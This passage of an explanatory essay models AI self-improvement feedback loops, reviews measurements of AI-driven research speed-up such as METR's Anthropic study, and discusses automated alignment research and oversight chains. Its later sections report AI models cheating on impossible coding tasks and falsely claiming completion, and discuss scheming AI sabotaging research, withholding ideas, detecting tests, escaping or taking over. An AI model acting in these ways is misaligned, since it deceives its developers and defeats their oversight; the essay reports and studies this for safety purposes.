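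In one of Burtsev's simulations, the number starts at 0.75, rises to about 1.06 as more of the benefit gets through to the next system, and returns to 0.75 by halfway to the limit. Even this brief, weak period above one has a large effect. Progress reaches half the distance to the limit in 13 years, compared with 24 without feedback, and four-fifths in 25 years, compared with 96. In a simulation with feedback five times as strong, it reaches these milestones after about 4.5 and 5 years, less than six months apart. These settings are again illustrative.

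A breakthrough could raise the limit and push the number above one again. AI progress might therefore go through several periods of acceleration, each ending when researchers exhaust one approach.

Forethought models the limit differently, by subtracting the same amount from r at every doubling so that r reaches zero at the ceiling. If r starts at 1.2 and the ceiling is 20 doublings away, each doubling lowers r by 0.06, so r falls below one after just over three doublings, or about a tenfold improvement. With λα at 0.6, the fifth doubling is the fastest and takes 85 per cent as long as the first. The eighth takes roughly as long as the first.

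Under this rule, if r starts at 1.2, progress accelerates for only the first sixth of the doublings, compared with half of them if r starts at 2, however distant the ceiling is. The size of an explosion therefore depends on how far above one r starts as well as on the distance to the ceiling. Forethought acknowledges that the rule is a very specific assumption and could be wrong in either direction. If r stayed high until just before the ceiling, acceleration would last much longer.

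### Laboratories that cross the threshold together

A company that measured its own loop might miss a larger one. Suppose that in each of two laboratories, one unit of improvement leads to 0.7 units of further improvement there and 0.4 units at the other laboratory, through published papers, shared software or staff who change jobs. An improvement that starts in the first laboratory then spreads as follows:

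| Round | First laboratory | Second laboratory | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.400 | 1.100 |
| 2 | 0.650 | 0.560 | 1.210 |
| 3 | 0.679 | 0.652 | 1.331 |

The total grows by 10 per cent a round, but the first laboratory sees the effect shrink for two rounds before it starts to grow.

The two laboratories have to help each other. If the second learns from the first and gives nothing back, the joint number is still 0.7, and every improvement eventually dies out. If it gives back 0.1, the joint number is 0.9. In general, for two laboratories like these, the joint number is 0.7 plus the square root of the product of the two transfers, so a very one-sided exchange adds little.

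Burtsev compares three hypothetical research environments. In the open environment, research groups exchange a lot, but each is individually below the threshold of one. In the closed environment, the leading laboratory starts exactly at that threshold. The open environment has a fifth less research effort than the closed one, yet it takes 2.8 years to get from the first milestone to the second, compared with 6.1 in the closed one. A third environment, with rival blocs that exchange less but put in the most effort, reaches the first milestone soonest but takes 4.5 years to reach the second. A policy that slows the leading company might therefore have little effect on the overall loop if improvements circulate freely, while a policy that restricts exchange could weaken the loop without slowing any one company much at first.

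### Which abilities accelerate

Cunningham and colleagues break the loop into links and give each a strength called an elasticity, which is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 per cent. In the main loop, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms. The strength of the loop is the product of these two elasticities. To this they add the direct effect of past progress on further progress, which is usually well below one because ideas get harder to find. Acceleration sustains itself if

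(direct effect) + (algorithms to capability) × (capability to new algorithms) > 1

Suppose the direct effect is 0.5, a 1 per cent improvement in algorithms raises capability by 0.8 per cent, and a 1 per cent rise in capability raises the rate of new improvements by 0.6 per cent. The total is 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.98, just below the threshold of 1. If the 0.6 rises to 0.7, the total is 1.06, which is above it. This is the same condition as before, with 1 − β as the direct effect and λ as the product of the other two numbers, but in this form researchers can measure each link separately.

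A link can weaken as AI improves, for instance because AI helps with only part of the work. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use 50 units of computing power, and AI improves the second so that it needs only a hundredth as much. The total falls by just under half, from 100 units to 50.5. Making the second process 1 per cent more efficient would have saved half a per cent of the total before this change, but now saves only about a hundredth of a per cent. Progress on the second process could keep accelerating with almost no further effect on the total. Shortages of good data, experiments or human judgement could weaken other links in a similar way.

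In the model Cunningham and colleagues use, the main loop needs only the narrow capabilities AI uses to improve AI. The broad capabilities that matter to the wider economy can also accelerate, but only if enough of the improvement in algorithms keeps carrying over to them.

This might fail if, for example, the annual growth rate of algorithmic efficiency rose from 50 to 100 to 200 per cent while the effect of a 1 per cent gain in efficiency on broad capabilities fell from 0.4 to 0.1 to 0.02 per cent. Broad capabilities would then grow at 20, 10 and 4 per cent a year. Researchers inside a laboratory would see algorithmic progress accelerate sharply, while the rest of the economy would see growth in broad capabilities slow down.

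This could happen because some abilities are much easier to test than others. A computer can check whether a program runs faster, so AI can practise millions of times and learn from the results, but no such check exists for good management or sound policy advice. Ord makes the related point that even unlimited computing power might not produce a system that excels where there is no clear way to score the answers.

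The line between narrow and broad acceleration is blurred, however. Cunningham and colleagues expect a narrow acceleration to reach other tasks whose answers are easy to check, including much of programming and mathematics, and think it could eventually spread to harder ones. A narrow acceleration could also matter a great deal without raising economic output. For example, a system exceptionally good at finding weaknesses in software would be dangerous even if it could not run a business.

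### When AI pays for its own computers

The models so far have held computing power fixed. In practice, more capable AI earns money, and companies spend the money on more computers and data. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues worked out in 2026 how such economic loops combine with the software loop, and Cunningham and colleagues build on their work. It has three channels:

- better AI improves algorithms, which make AI better;
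- better AI pays for more computing power and data to train models, which make AI better even if algorithms stay the same;
- better AI pays for more computing power for research, which leads to better algorithms.

Acceleration sustains itself when the strengths of these channels add up to more than one, assuming that neither past algorithmic progress nor the second channel could sustain it alone. With strengths of 0.72, 0.20 and 0.16, for example, the total is 1.08, so the whole system crosses the threshold even though software alone falls well short.

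This also changes what counts as an outside input. Extra computers are part of the loop if income from better AI pays for them, but an outside input if investors pay for them for unrelated reasons. A company that kept its computing budget fixed would test only the software loop, and a negative result would not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the larger loop, which includes computers bought with income from better AI.

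The economic loops can operate through one company's revenue or across a whole economy. Cunningham and colleagues think the company-level loop is clearly operating already, but that does not mean it is strong enough to sustain acceleration. They expect the larger economic loops to be slower than the software loop. Power stations, chip factories and data centres take years to build, and a longer cycle delays the effect of each improvement even when the total is above one. An economy could therefore have crossed the threshold while its growth still looked ordinary.

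## Is AI research past that point? The measurements

If AI did all the research on a fixed stock of computers, progress would speed up only if r, the returns to research, were above one. AI does not yet do all the research, so the available estimates of r come from software that people improved.

### Returns to past research

When efficiency and research effort both grow steadily, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. If a program becomes twice as efficient every twelve months and the effort spent on it doubles every ten months, r is 10/12, or 0.83.

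Computer chess, the best-documented case, gives the same figure. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, calculated it in *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* from the records of Stockfish, a chess program whose developers test each proposed change and estimate how much strength it adds. The paper converts those gains into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect, and uses the number of tests to measure effort. The estimate of 0.83 has a standard error of 0.15, which gives a 95 per cent interval of about 0.54 to 1.12. Most, but not all, of that range is below one.

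Epoch AI also looked at image recognition, reinforcement learning and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving software. The middle estimate of r was above one in all four, though none of the results rules out a value below one. For each field, Epoch AI had only an average rate of improvement over several years and measured research effort by counting the people who published relevant work, so it gives more weight to chess. Research seems to have unusually high returns in software. For the whole American economy, the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated r at 0.32, and Epoch AI got 0.25 when it repeated the calculation.

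In a March 2025 report for Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson used this kind of evidence to argue that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. The evidence is consistent with that conclusion but does not establish it, partly because the data have several flaws.

These estimates are flawed partly because nobody can count all the research effort. A count of papers on language models leaves out the image-recognition research that produced residual connections, a design that language models now rely on, and a count of one company's staff leaves out academics and rival companies. If the missing effort grew more slowly than the measured effort, the true r is higher than the estimate. In the example above, total effort might have doubled every 14 months rather than every 10, which would raise r from 0.83 to 1.17.

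Progress is also hard to measure. An average over several years cannot show whether improvement sped up or slowed down, so the calculation has to assume a steady rate. The theory concerns the computing power needed to run AI, because that determines how many AI researchers a fixed stock of computers can support. But some of the figures measure other kinds of efficiency. The image recognition figures measure the computing power needed to train a model, and the reinforcement learning figures measure how much practice a model needs.

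The largest gap is that no historical data cover anything like the situation the theory describes. The underlying model comes from economies whose research workforce grows by a few per cent a year, but automation could multiply the AI research workforce many times over within a few years.

### Computing power as a bottleneck

Chips and software have improved at similarly rapid rates, and Epoch AI suggests that better hardware may have let researchers explore more complex algorithms. If so, a large number of AI researchers with no new computers might soon run short of experiments they could run.

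How much this matters depends on whether more thinking can replace more experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of computing power, σ is the percentage by which a company increases its computing power per worker. A common formula for the research effort F that a company gets from computing power K and labour L is

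F = [½K^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

When σ is exactly 1, this becomes √(KL). The table shows F when K stays at 1 and labour grows.

| Labour | Effort if σ = 0.5 | Effort if σ = 1 | Effort if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 2.00 | 100 | 2,550 |

If σ is 0.5 and computing power has a weight of one-half in the formula, a larger workforce can at most double the research effort. If the weight were one-tenth, effort could rise up to tenfold.

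*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) works out the conditions for explosive growth from software alone in each case. If σ is above 1, an r above 1 is enough. If σ is exactly 1, r has to be above 2 when computing power accounts for half of research spending, and above 3 when it accounts for two-thirds. If σ is below 1, an explosion requires new ideas to get easier to find as research advances. In that case, human researchers could have set off the explosion without any AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

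They then estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when computing power became much cheaper relative to wages. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Their main version gave a σ of 2.58, which means that a company uses about six times as much computing power per employee when its relative price halves, so the two inputs are easy to substitute for each other.

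A second version measured computing power by how many experiments it allows on models close in size to the company's largest. It gave an estimate for σ of −0.10. In the theory σ cannot be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

The two versions lead to different interpretations of the same history. Suppose the price of a unit of computing power falls to a tenth of what it was, while the leading models come to need 100 times as many units. A full-size experiment then costs ten times as much. Over the decade, the companies spent a growing share of their money on computing power. If the price is measured per unit, they appear to have switched to something that became cheaper, which is how buyers treat substitutes. If it is measured per experiment, they spent more on something that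 had become more expensive, presumably because they could not do without it.

Better data might settle the question, but the companies do not publish how much computing power they use for research. Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always one-third of what the company used for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This especially weakens the second version, because it amounts to assuming that the number of near-full-size experiments never changed. The first version has better data. If it were correct, though, accounting for the size of training runs should not change σ, but doing so moves it from 2.58 to about zero.

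Both versions also describe human researchers. An AI system that was better than people at predicting full-size results from small experiments, or at choosing which experiments to run, would get more out of the same computers. We cannot tell from past spending whether AI will become that good.

### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of the loop from recent data on AI. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one scale so that models from different years can be compared. They calculate that acceleration would sustain itself if each additional point on the index raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15 per cent. They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by about 9 per cent since coding agents appeared.

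The gap widens quickly over several points. A ten-point rise would have to make research about 4 times as productive to keep pace with the growing difficulty of the work, but at 9 per cent a point it makes research only 2.4 times as productive. In Burtsev's terms, the reproduction number is roughly 0.6. Cunningham and colleagues call the calibration tentative and say there is ample evidence that the 9 per cent figure has been rising, so they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

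The 9 per cent figure relies on reports of how much AI speeds up engineers, which are hard to verify. METR, the organisation behind the time-horizon measure, found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers about 20 per cent slower in the first half of 2025. It started a larger trial that August but no longer trusts the data. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that a growing number of developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. The trial therefore probably lost many of the developers AI helps most, and underestimated the benefit. Some participants also ran several AI agents at once, so it was hard to tell how long each task took.

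Surveying staff also has problems. In May 2026, METR (2026) criticised a staff survey used in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, framing and coarse questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative.

Counting output does not solve the problem either, because code that nobody adopts does not help to build the next model. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers produced eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as before, but says this almost certainly overstates the real productivity gain. In one of METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that under standard economic assumptions the eightfold rise implies that coding agents alone make a researcher more than twice as productive. Another note reports that maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written code changes that passed the automatic tests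 in a popular benchmark.

The futurist and novelist Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, thinks the loop is much weaker than 9 per cent against 15 per cent would suggest. He estimates that it would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, which means a reproduction number between 0.1 and 0.2. Naam accepts that AI is already helping to improve itself and expects extremely fast progress compared with almost any other technology. But he argues that improvements get harder to find, so even a constant pace takes exponentially growing resources. Better AI may be needed just to maintain that pace. Real research is also harder than benchmarks, so impressive benchmark gains may bring much smaller gains in practice.

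If this argument is right, a steady pace of progress doesn't show that AI is contributing little to research, because AI could be contributing a great deal and only making up for the increasing difficulty. Naam also wrote in September 2026 that there were no signs of runaway acceleration, though he acknowledged that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI and that he might be doing the same. Six weeks later, METR published evidence that progress at one company had sped up considerably.

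### METR's study of Anthropic

METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power used for training, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

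The main measurement used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast scores had risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose between March 2024 and October 2025. The new rate was 1.9 times the old one, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR could include models that Anthropic had never released. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that METR could put them on the same timeline as public models by dating each from when most Anthropic employees got access to it. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that including the internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Including them also made it harder to argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate.

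The estimate depends heavily on the method of analysis. Other choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR says this last figure may be lower because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models were too low, which would exaggerate the company's later progress, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

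METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. On the central estimate, AI alone would have raised the rate of progress to about 1.7 times its earlier level. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, was not the cause. It is much less certain about AI's exact share, and thinks other factors probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025.

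Progress has accelerated for other reasons before. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a clear acceleration on several measures that seems to have begun in 2024 with reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. A new method like this can speed up progress for a time even if AI contributes nothing to the research. Epoch AI adds that progress may have sped up less on tasks whose answers are hard to check, and METR's study has the same limitation.

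Outsiders cannot check METR's main reasons for its conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because that evidence could help rival developers. The redactions cover important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divides computing power between making models more capable and making them safe.

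METR had reasons to be lenient and took some steps to guard against leniency. One team member received a job offer from Anthropic during talks with the company. The member declined it, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions. The study is still far better evidence than a company's own claims, but only METR and Anthropic can judge how well the hidden data support the 80 per cent figure.

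### Why a doubling does not show a gain above one

METR measured progress while Anthropic was still adding computers and staff. Training compute kept growing, though no faster than before. The study therefore did not test whether progress would keep speeding up with those inputs fixed.

A loop that could not sustain itself can easily double the rate of progress. Suppose outside inputs grow at a steady rate and the reproduction number, R, stays below one. In the economists' model, progress then settles at a faster steady rate than it would have had without the loop, by a factor of

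1/(1 − R)

The same formula applies to a microphone and loudspeaker whose feedback dies out. An R of 0.5 doubles the rate of progress. METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 corresponds to an R between 0.33 and 0.64, and the rough figure of 0.6 from Cunningham and colleagues would eventually make progress 2.5 times as fast. In all these cases, progress would slow down if Anthropic stopped adding staff and computers.

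A loop with R above one could have produced METR's result, because it would also pass through a doubling on the way to faster growth. A single comparison of two periods cannot distinguish these possibilities, but it is evidence against a very weak loop. If AI caused most of the speed-up, Naam's figures of 0.1 to 0.2 look too low for Anthropic, because they would raise the rate by only 11 to 25 per cent.

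Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that the doubling is much more significant than it seems, because capability grows through both better software and more training compute. If software supplied half of past progress and growth in computing power has not changed, software progress must become three times as fast for total progress to become twice as fast. If software supplied two-thirds, it must become 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it. She works at METR but had no part in the study and did not see the redacted evidence.

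Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally and σ is one, progress is proportional to the square root of labour, so a two- to threefold speed-up requires 4 to 9 times as much effective labour. Cotra estimates about 10 times, because problems have also become harder. Anthropic staff informally report about 12. A tenfold increase would mean that each researcher gets ten days of work done in a day, which Anthropic probably could not have achieved by hiring any number of people.

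This calculation assumes an answer to the dispute over bottlenecks. In the table above, if σ is 0.5, no amount of labour can more than double research effort, so tripling it would require more experiments. METR's result is therefore some evidence against the strictest version of the bottleneck. That evidence would be stronger if METR's public finding covered the computing power Anthropic uses for experiments as well as for training.

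Cotra calculates that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Mowshowitz describes progress as several months ahead of the scenario in *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's forecast of rapid self-improvement. He also writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Both extrapolations assume that the acceleration compounds, which the available data do not establish.

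Some evidence favours compounding. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. Anthropic's researchers also described early signs that AI might soon contribute to the most important parts of model training without human help, though METR found that it could not yet make highly significant contributions there on its own. If AI gains that ability, the share of research it can speed up will grow, and so will the loop's gain.

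### The thresholds companies set for themselves

Anthropic has its own threshold for automated research, in the Responsible Scaling Policy that sets out how the company manages the risks of its models. As Cotra summarises the July 2026 version, AI has "dramatically accelerated" progress when two conditions hold:

- Anthropic observes or expects overall progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research;
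- the cause is plausibly AI that automates research, as opposed to more computing power or other inputs.

Brinsa reports that in August Anthropic publicly described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. In the private version of its risk report, which METR was allowed to read, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two. It considered this estimate more likely too high than too low, but thought it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from one of the private report's indicators that progress was 1.97 times as fast, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

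In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. By early November, Anthropic had told prospective investors that it might "imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, while Cotra read METR's figures as showing that the company had already met it.

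A threshold of this kind is useful because AI can reach it before research is fully automated. METR had criticised Anthropic's February report for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all of it. But a doubling is a level of speed, which is weak evidence about the gain.

The threshold is also hard to apply, because half of the test is a judgement about causes and the other half depends on the choice of baseline. Reasonable analyses of the same data estimate that progress is anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 times as fast, so the available measurements can't distinguish 1.97 from 2.03.

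### Measurements that would settle the question

A good test would hold everything fixed except the AI. A laboratory could give several teams with similar staff the same computing power and the same problem, such as halving the cost of training a model to a given standard. It could then randomly assign each team an older or a newer AI system. Every team would have AI, so this design would avoid the refusals to work without it that spoiled METR's trial.

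By Cunningham and colleagues' calibration, if the newer system is ten points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the teams that use it would have to be at least 4 times as productive for acceleration to sustain itself. If they are only about 2.4 times as productive, the loop is no stronger than currently estimated.

That would measure how much improvements in AI help research, but not how quickly the research gets harder. To measure that too, the laboratory would need to repeat the exercise over several rounds with the same staff and computers, each time using AI improved by the previous round's discoveries. The software loop would have a gain above one over that period if each doubling of efficiency took less time than the last, and below one if each took longer. A few rounds could show whether acceleration was sustaining itself at the time, but not how long it would last.

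Other experiments could address the dispute over computing power. Laboratories could assign computing budgets to research teams at random, to separate the effect of a larger budget from the quality of the team. If teams with strong AI and little computing power kept up with teams that had much more, σ would probably be above one. Laboratories could also test whether improvements discovered on small models still work on the largest ones. Only a few companies can afford that test, because it takes enough computing power to train a leading model.

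Companies could also help by publishing figures they already have or could easily collect. Cunningham and colleagues ask for three:

- how quickly algorithmic efficiency is growing inside each laboratory;
- how research spending divides between people, data, computing power for experiments, and computing power for running AI researchers;
- how much AI contributes directly to research, for example the share of technical advances it produces.

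The spending figures would replace the assumption that research always uses one-third as much computing power as training. Counting advances is possible in principle, because METR has already done it for a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, classifying the contributions of people and AI agents. Inside a company, someone would also have to decide how much each advance was worth.

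Measures of capability also need work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure, and that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, meaning models already score close to the maximum. A model cannot show much improvement on a test it has nearly mastered, so a real acceleration could look like a slowdown.

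Even without a controlled experiment, METR could learn a lot by repeating its study every few months. If staff and computing power kept growing at their usual rates and the loop had a constant gain below one, the speed-up would level off, for instance rising from 1.9 to 2.2 and then 2.3 times the old rate. With a gain above one, it would keep climbing, perhaps to 3 and then to 5. Anthropic would have to disclose any change in its spending on computers, because the larger economic loop could produce the same figures.

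## The argument that aligned AI can align its successors

If AI can speed up the research that makes AI more capable, it may be able to speed up alignment research too. In 2022 Jan Leike, who then led alignment work at OpenAI, based a plan on this idea. People may not be clever enough to align a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds human ability, but they might be able to build a less capable AI that is aligned well enough to do useful alignment research. That AI could then help them align the next one.

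### A minimal system for alignment research

Leike called the first system in the chain a "minimum viable product", a term from business. It would not have to be smarter than the best human experts, because it could work faster and a company could run many copies. It would not have to be perfectly aligned either. Alignment research does not require an AI to act in the outside world or browse the open internet, and a system that withheld some of what it knew could still be useful.

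The plan relies on people being able to check the system's work. Leike said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that judging work is easier than producing it for many tasks, including alignment research. People could then ask an AI for a million ideas and pick out the best. Leike added that if people cannot recognise a good idea even with AI help, they will also overlook good ideas from human researchers.

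Generating a million ideas may help less than it seems. Suppose one idea in 1,000 is sound, and one in 100 is unsound but convincing enough to pass review. A million ideas then yield 1,000 sound ones and about 10,000 unsound ones that pass, so only one in 11 of those that pass is sound. Better checking would increase that share, but generating more ideas would not.

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever. AXRP's *24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview, describes the team's four-year plan to work out how to build a trustworthy AI researcher of roughly human ability and then use it to solve the rest of the alignment problem. OpenAI has since closed the team. Leike moved to Anthropic, whose researchers have tested parts of the idea.

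The philosopher Joe Carlsmith defended the plan at length in two essays in 2025. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* argues that an automated researcher is no harder to build than an aligned superintelligence. People who could align a superintelligence unaided could therefore build the researcher too, and people who could build only the researcher might then align a superintelligence with its help. They could keep reviewing its work and step in when they saw a problem. However, this argument only addresses what people could build, and they would also need to know whether they had succeeded.

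### Useful before dangerous

AI has to become good enough at alignment research to help, and trustworthy enough to rely on, before it becomes capable enough to overpower people. In the earlier of the two essays, Carlsmith calls the range of abilities in which AI systems can greatly improve safety but cannot disempower humanity, given the defences people have built, a "sweet spot".

There may be no such range, if the abilities that make an AI a good researcher also let it take over. Or the range may exist but be so narrow that AI passes through it too quickly to be of use. People may also have enough time but fail to get good research out of the systems. Better computer security and monitoring would widen the range by making it harder for an AI to take over. Faster progress shortens the time available. If AI would take two years to cross the range at the old pace, it would take one year at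 the doubled pace that METR estimated for Anthropic.

If society can slow AI development only briefly, there is a case for doing so inside the sweet spot, where AI can use the extra time. Carlsmith does not consider this case decisive, because companies that race ahead and promise to slow down at the last moment may not do so, and earlier restraint might give them practice. Above the sweet spot, safety depends partly on AI systems' motives, so research must have made those motives reliably good by then.

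Carlsmith describes a race between two feedback loops. In one, more capable AI speeds up capability research. In the other, safe AI improves safety, which lets people use more capable AI safely. The safety loop has to stay ahead of the capability loop or restrain it. But restraint slows the safety loop too, because it delays the more capable AI that could have helped.

### How errors pass down the chain

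Let an AI's error be the share of its important decisions that its developers would reject if they fully understood them. Suppose each generation multiplies this error by a factor k, the gain of this loop. Successive generations approach full alignment if k is below one and move further from it if k is above one. For example, five generations would reduce an initial error of 10 per cent to 3.3 per cent if k were 0.8, but raise it to 25 per cent if k were 1.2.

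Between one generation and the next, the jump in capability adds error, because new abilities create new ways to go wrong. Checking and repair then remove some of it. If the jump multiplies the error by j and checking removes a share c,

k = j(1 − c)

If j is 1.6, k is 0.8 when checks remove half of the errors and 1.2 when they remove a quarter. In the second case, errors increase from one generation to the next even though developers fix many of them each time.

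Checking also takes time. Suppose each month of checking removes 20 per cent of the remaining errors. With j at 1.6, two months of checking bring k down to 1.02, and three months bring it down to 0.82. A company that cuts the time between generations from three months to six weeks raises k to 1.14, unless AI speeds up the checking as well.

Even with k at 0.8, if each generation also adds one percentage point of new errors, the total settles at 5 per cent, which could be far too high for a system able to overpower people.

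Because the AI does much of the checking, k may also depend on how well aligned the AI is. Suppose the share of errors that checking removes is 50 per cent minus the AI's own error rate. With j at 1.6, an AI with a 10 per cent error rate produces slightly better successors, while one with a 15 per cent error rate produces worse ones. The boundary is at 12.5 per cent, and AIs that start below it are in a basin like the one in Christiano's argument about corrigibility. These numbers are invented. Nobody has measured k, partly because there is no agreed way to measure the error.

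### Does alignment have to come first?

Critics say the plan needs aligned AI in order to produce aligned AI. Carlsmith quotes Leahy and colleagues, who in 2024 called this an "ordering error" and complained that such plans implicitly solve alignment somewhere along the way. MIRI's leaders went further and thought, as of early 2024, that people should not attempt technical alignment until they had found a way to enhance human intelligence.

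Supporters can reply that alignment comes in degrees, and that the first system only has to be aligned enough for k to fall below one. Carlsmith adds that this system's work can be narrow. An AI that runs experiments on other models may not need long-term goals or much knowledge of its own situation, so it may lack what it would need to plan to seize power. Anthropic's "bumpers" strategy sets a similarly modest standard.

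The reply is weakest if the AI is scheming, that is, secretly and strategically pursuing an aim of its own. A scheming AI could sabotage its research, or hold back good ideas and let its developers think it had none. Carlsmith hopes that the first capable systems will not scheme, or that developers will be able to detect and prevent it. If neither happens, developers might still get useful research from a scheming AI if they could check the results thoroughly and stop the AI from escaping or manipulating people. He finds this option frightening and would use it only long enough to learn how to build systems that do not scheme.

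In April 2025, Carlsmith thought it quite unlikely that then-current models were scheming. Developers would have to establish that scheming is unlikely again for each new generation. AISI's sabotage tests on Anthropic's models suggest that newer models are not always safer.

### Judging the research

The easiest research to check is measured by a score, such as how often a model cheats on a set of tests. In most sciences the judgement is less mechanical, but experiments, predictions and mathematics still constrain it. Carlsmith puts much of alignment research in this second group and calls it empirical. Alignment researchers have an advantage over most biologists because they can run experiments on AI models at computer speed and look inside the models.

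Conceptual research is work that people have to judge before they can test it, such as philosophy, long-range forecasting or a plan for aligning superintelligence. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it does not count because mathematics and experiments could test it. People have a much poorer record of agreeing about conceptual research than about work they can test, and Carlsmith expects the evaluation problem to be worst for conceptual research.

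He proposes to automate the empirical work first and use it to find better ways to check the rest. For instance, researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of an AI's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can reproduce them with the AI's help. They could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test which tools help people find them. They could also train an AI on easy problems and check its answers to harder ones, to learn how it might behave on problems too hard to check.

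People can also judge work by how it came about. A detective may believe a suspect's detailed alibi partly because few people could invent one so consistent. A superintelligence could, so the same alibi from it would be much weaker evidence. Reviewers of AI research therefore need evidence about the AI as well as its output, such as its internal activity or its behaviour across many tests.

This reply makes the plan less circular, but the first automated researcher still needs a safety case, an argument that it is safe to use. Carlsmith accepts that making this case is partly conceptual work, but he is cautiously optimistic that people can do it without a major conceptual breakthrough, much as they could build an AI physicist without doing much physics.

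Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that the chain can fail even if no AI schemes. In the version they consider, each generation of AI helps people estimate the probability that the next one is scheming. The estimate combines the results of many indirect tests, and somebody has to judge what each result means and how much the tests depend on each other.

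Suppose people start out thinking that a new model is as likely to be scheming as not. Ten papers then each report a result that is twice as likely if the model is not scheming. If the papers are independent, the probability of scheming drops to 1 in 1,025. But suppose all ten rely on one theory of how AI models behave, and there is a 10 per cent chance that the theory is wrong and the papers provide no evidence either way. The probability of scheming is then about 5 per cent, roughly 50 times higher, even if the papers contain no other mistakes.

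People make such mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect an AI's mistakes to be harder to catch. Training an AI to satisfy reviewers removes the errors they notice and leaves the ones they miss. Copies of one model are likely to share blind spots. AIs may also make mistakes that no human would think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test", which reveals to the model being tested that it is in a test. Current models already misreport difficult work. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 per cent of the time by default, and in 29 per cent of samples OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished.

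In most sciences, later work exposes errors. Physicists believed for decades that an ether carried light waves, until experiments and relativity led them to abandon the idea. In alignment, researchers may discover an error when a dangerous system is released.

In scalable oversight, AI helps with the checking. It might break a hard question into smaller, easier ones, or argue both sides before a human judge. Carlsmith doubts that even a large team of untrained people could assess new work in string theory this way, though he expects research at the level of human experts to be easier to assess than superhuman research. Bowkis and colleagues add that some of the smaller questions will still need difficult judgements, and that existing methods have no good way to combine answers that depend on each other.

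### Chains of oversight

Developers could also use a trusted model to oversee a slightly stronger one, then use the stronger model to oversee the next. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how often such a chain would succeed. They had language models play four games in which a "Guard" tries to stop a "Houdini" from evading it:

- in Mafia, five villagers try to identify a hidden killer;
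- in Debate, a judge chooses between two debaters who defend opposite answers;
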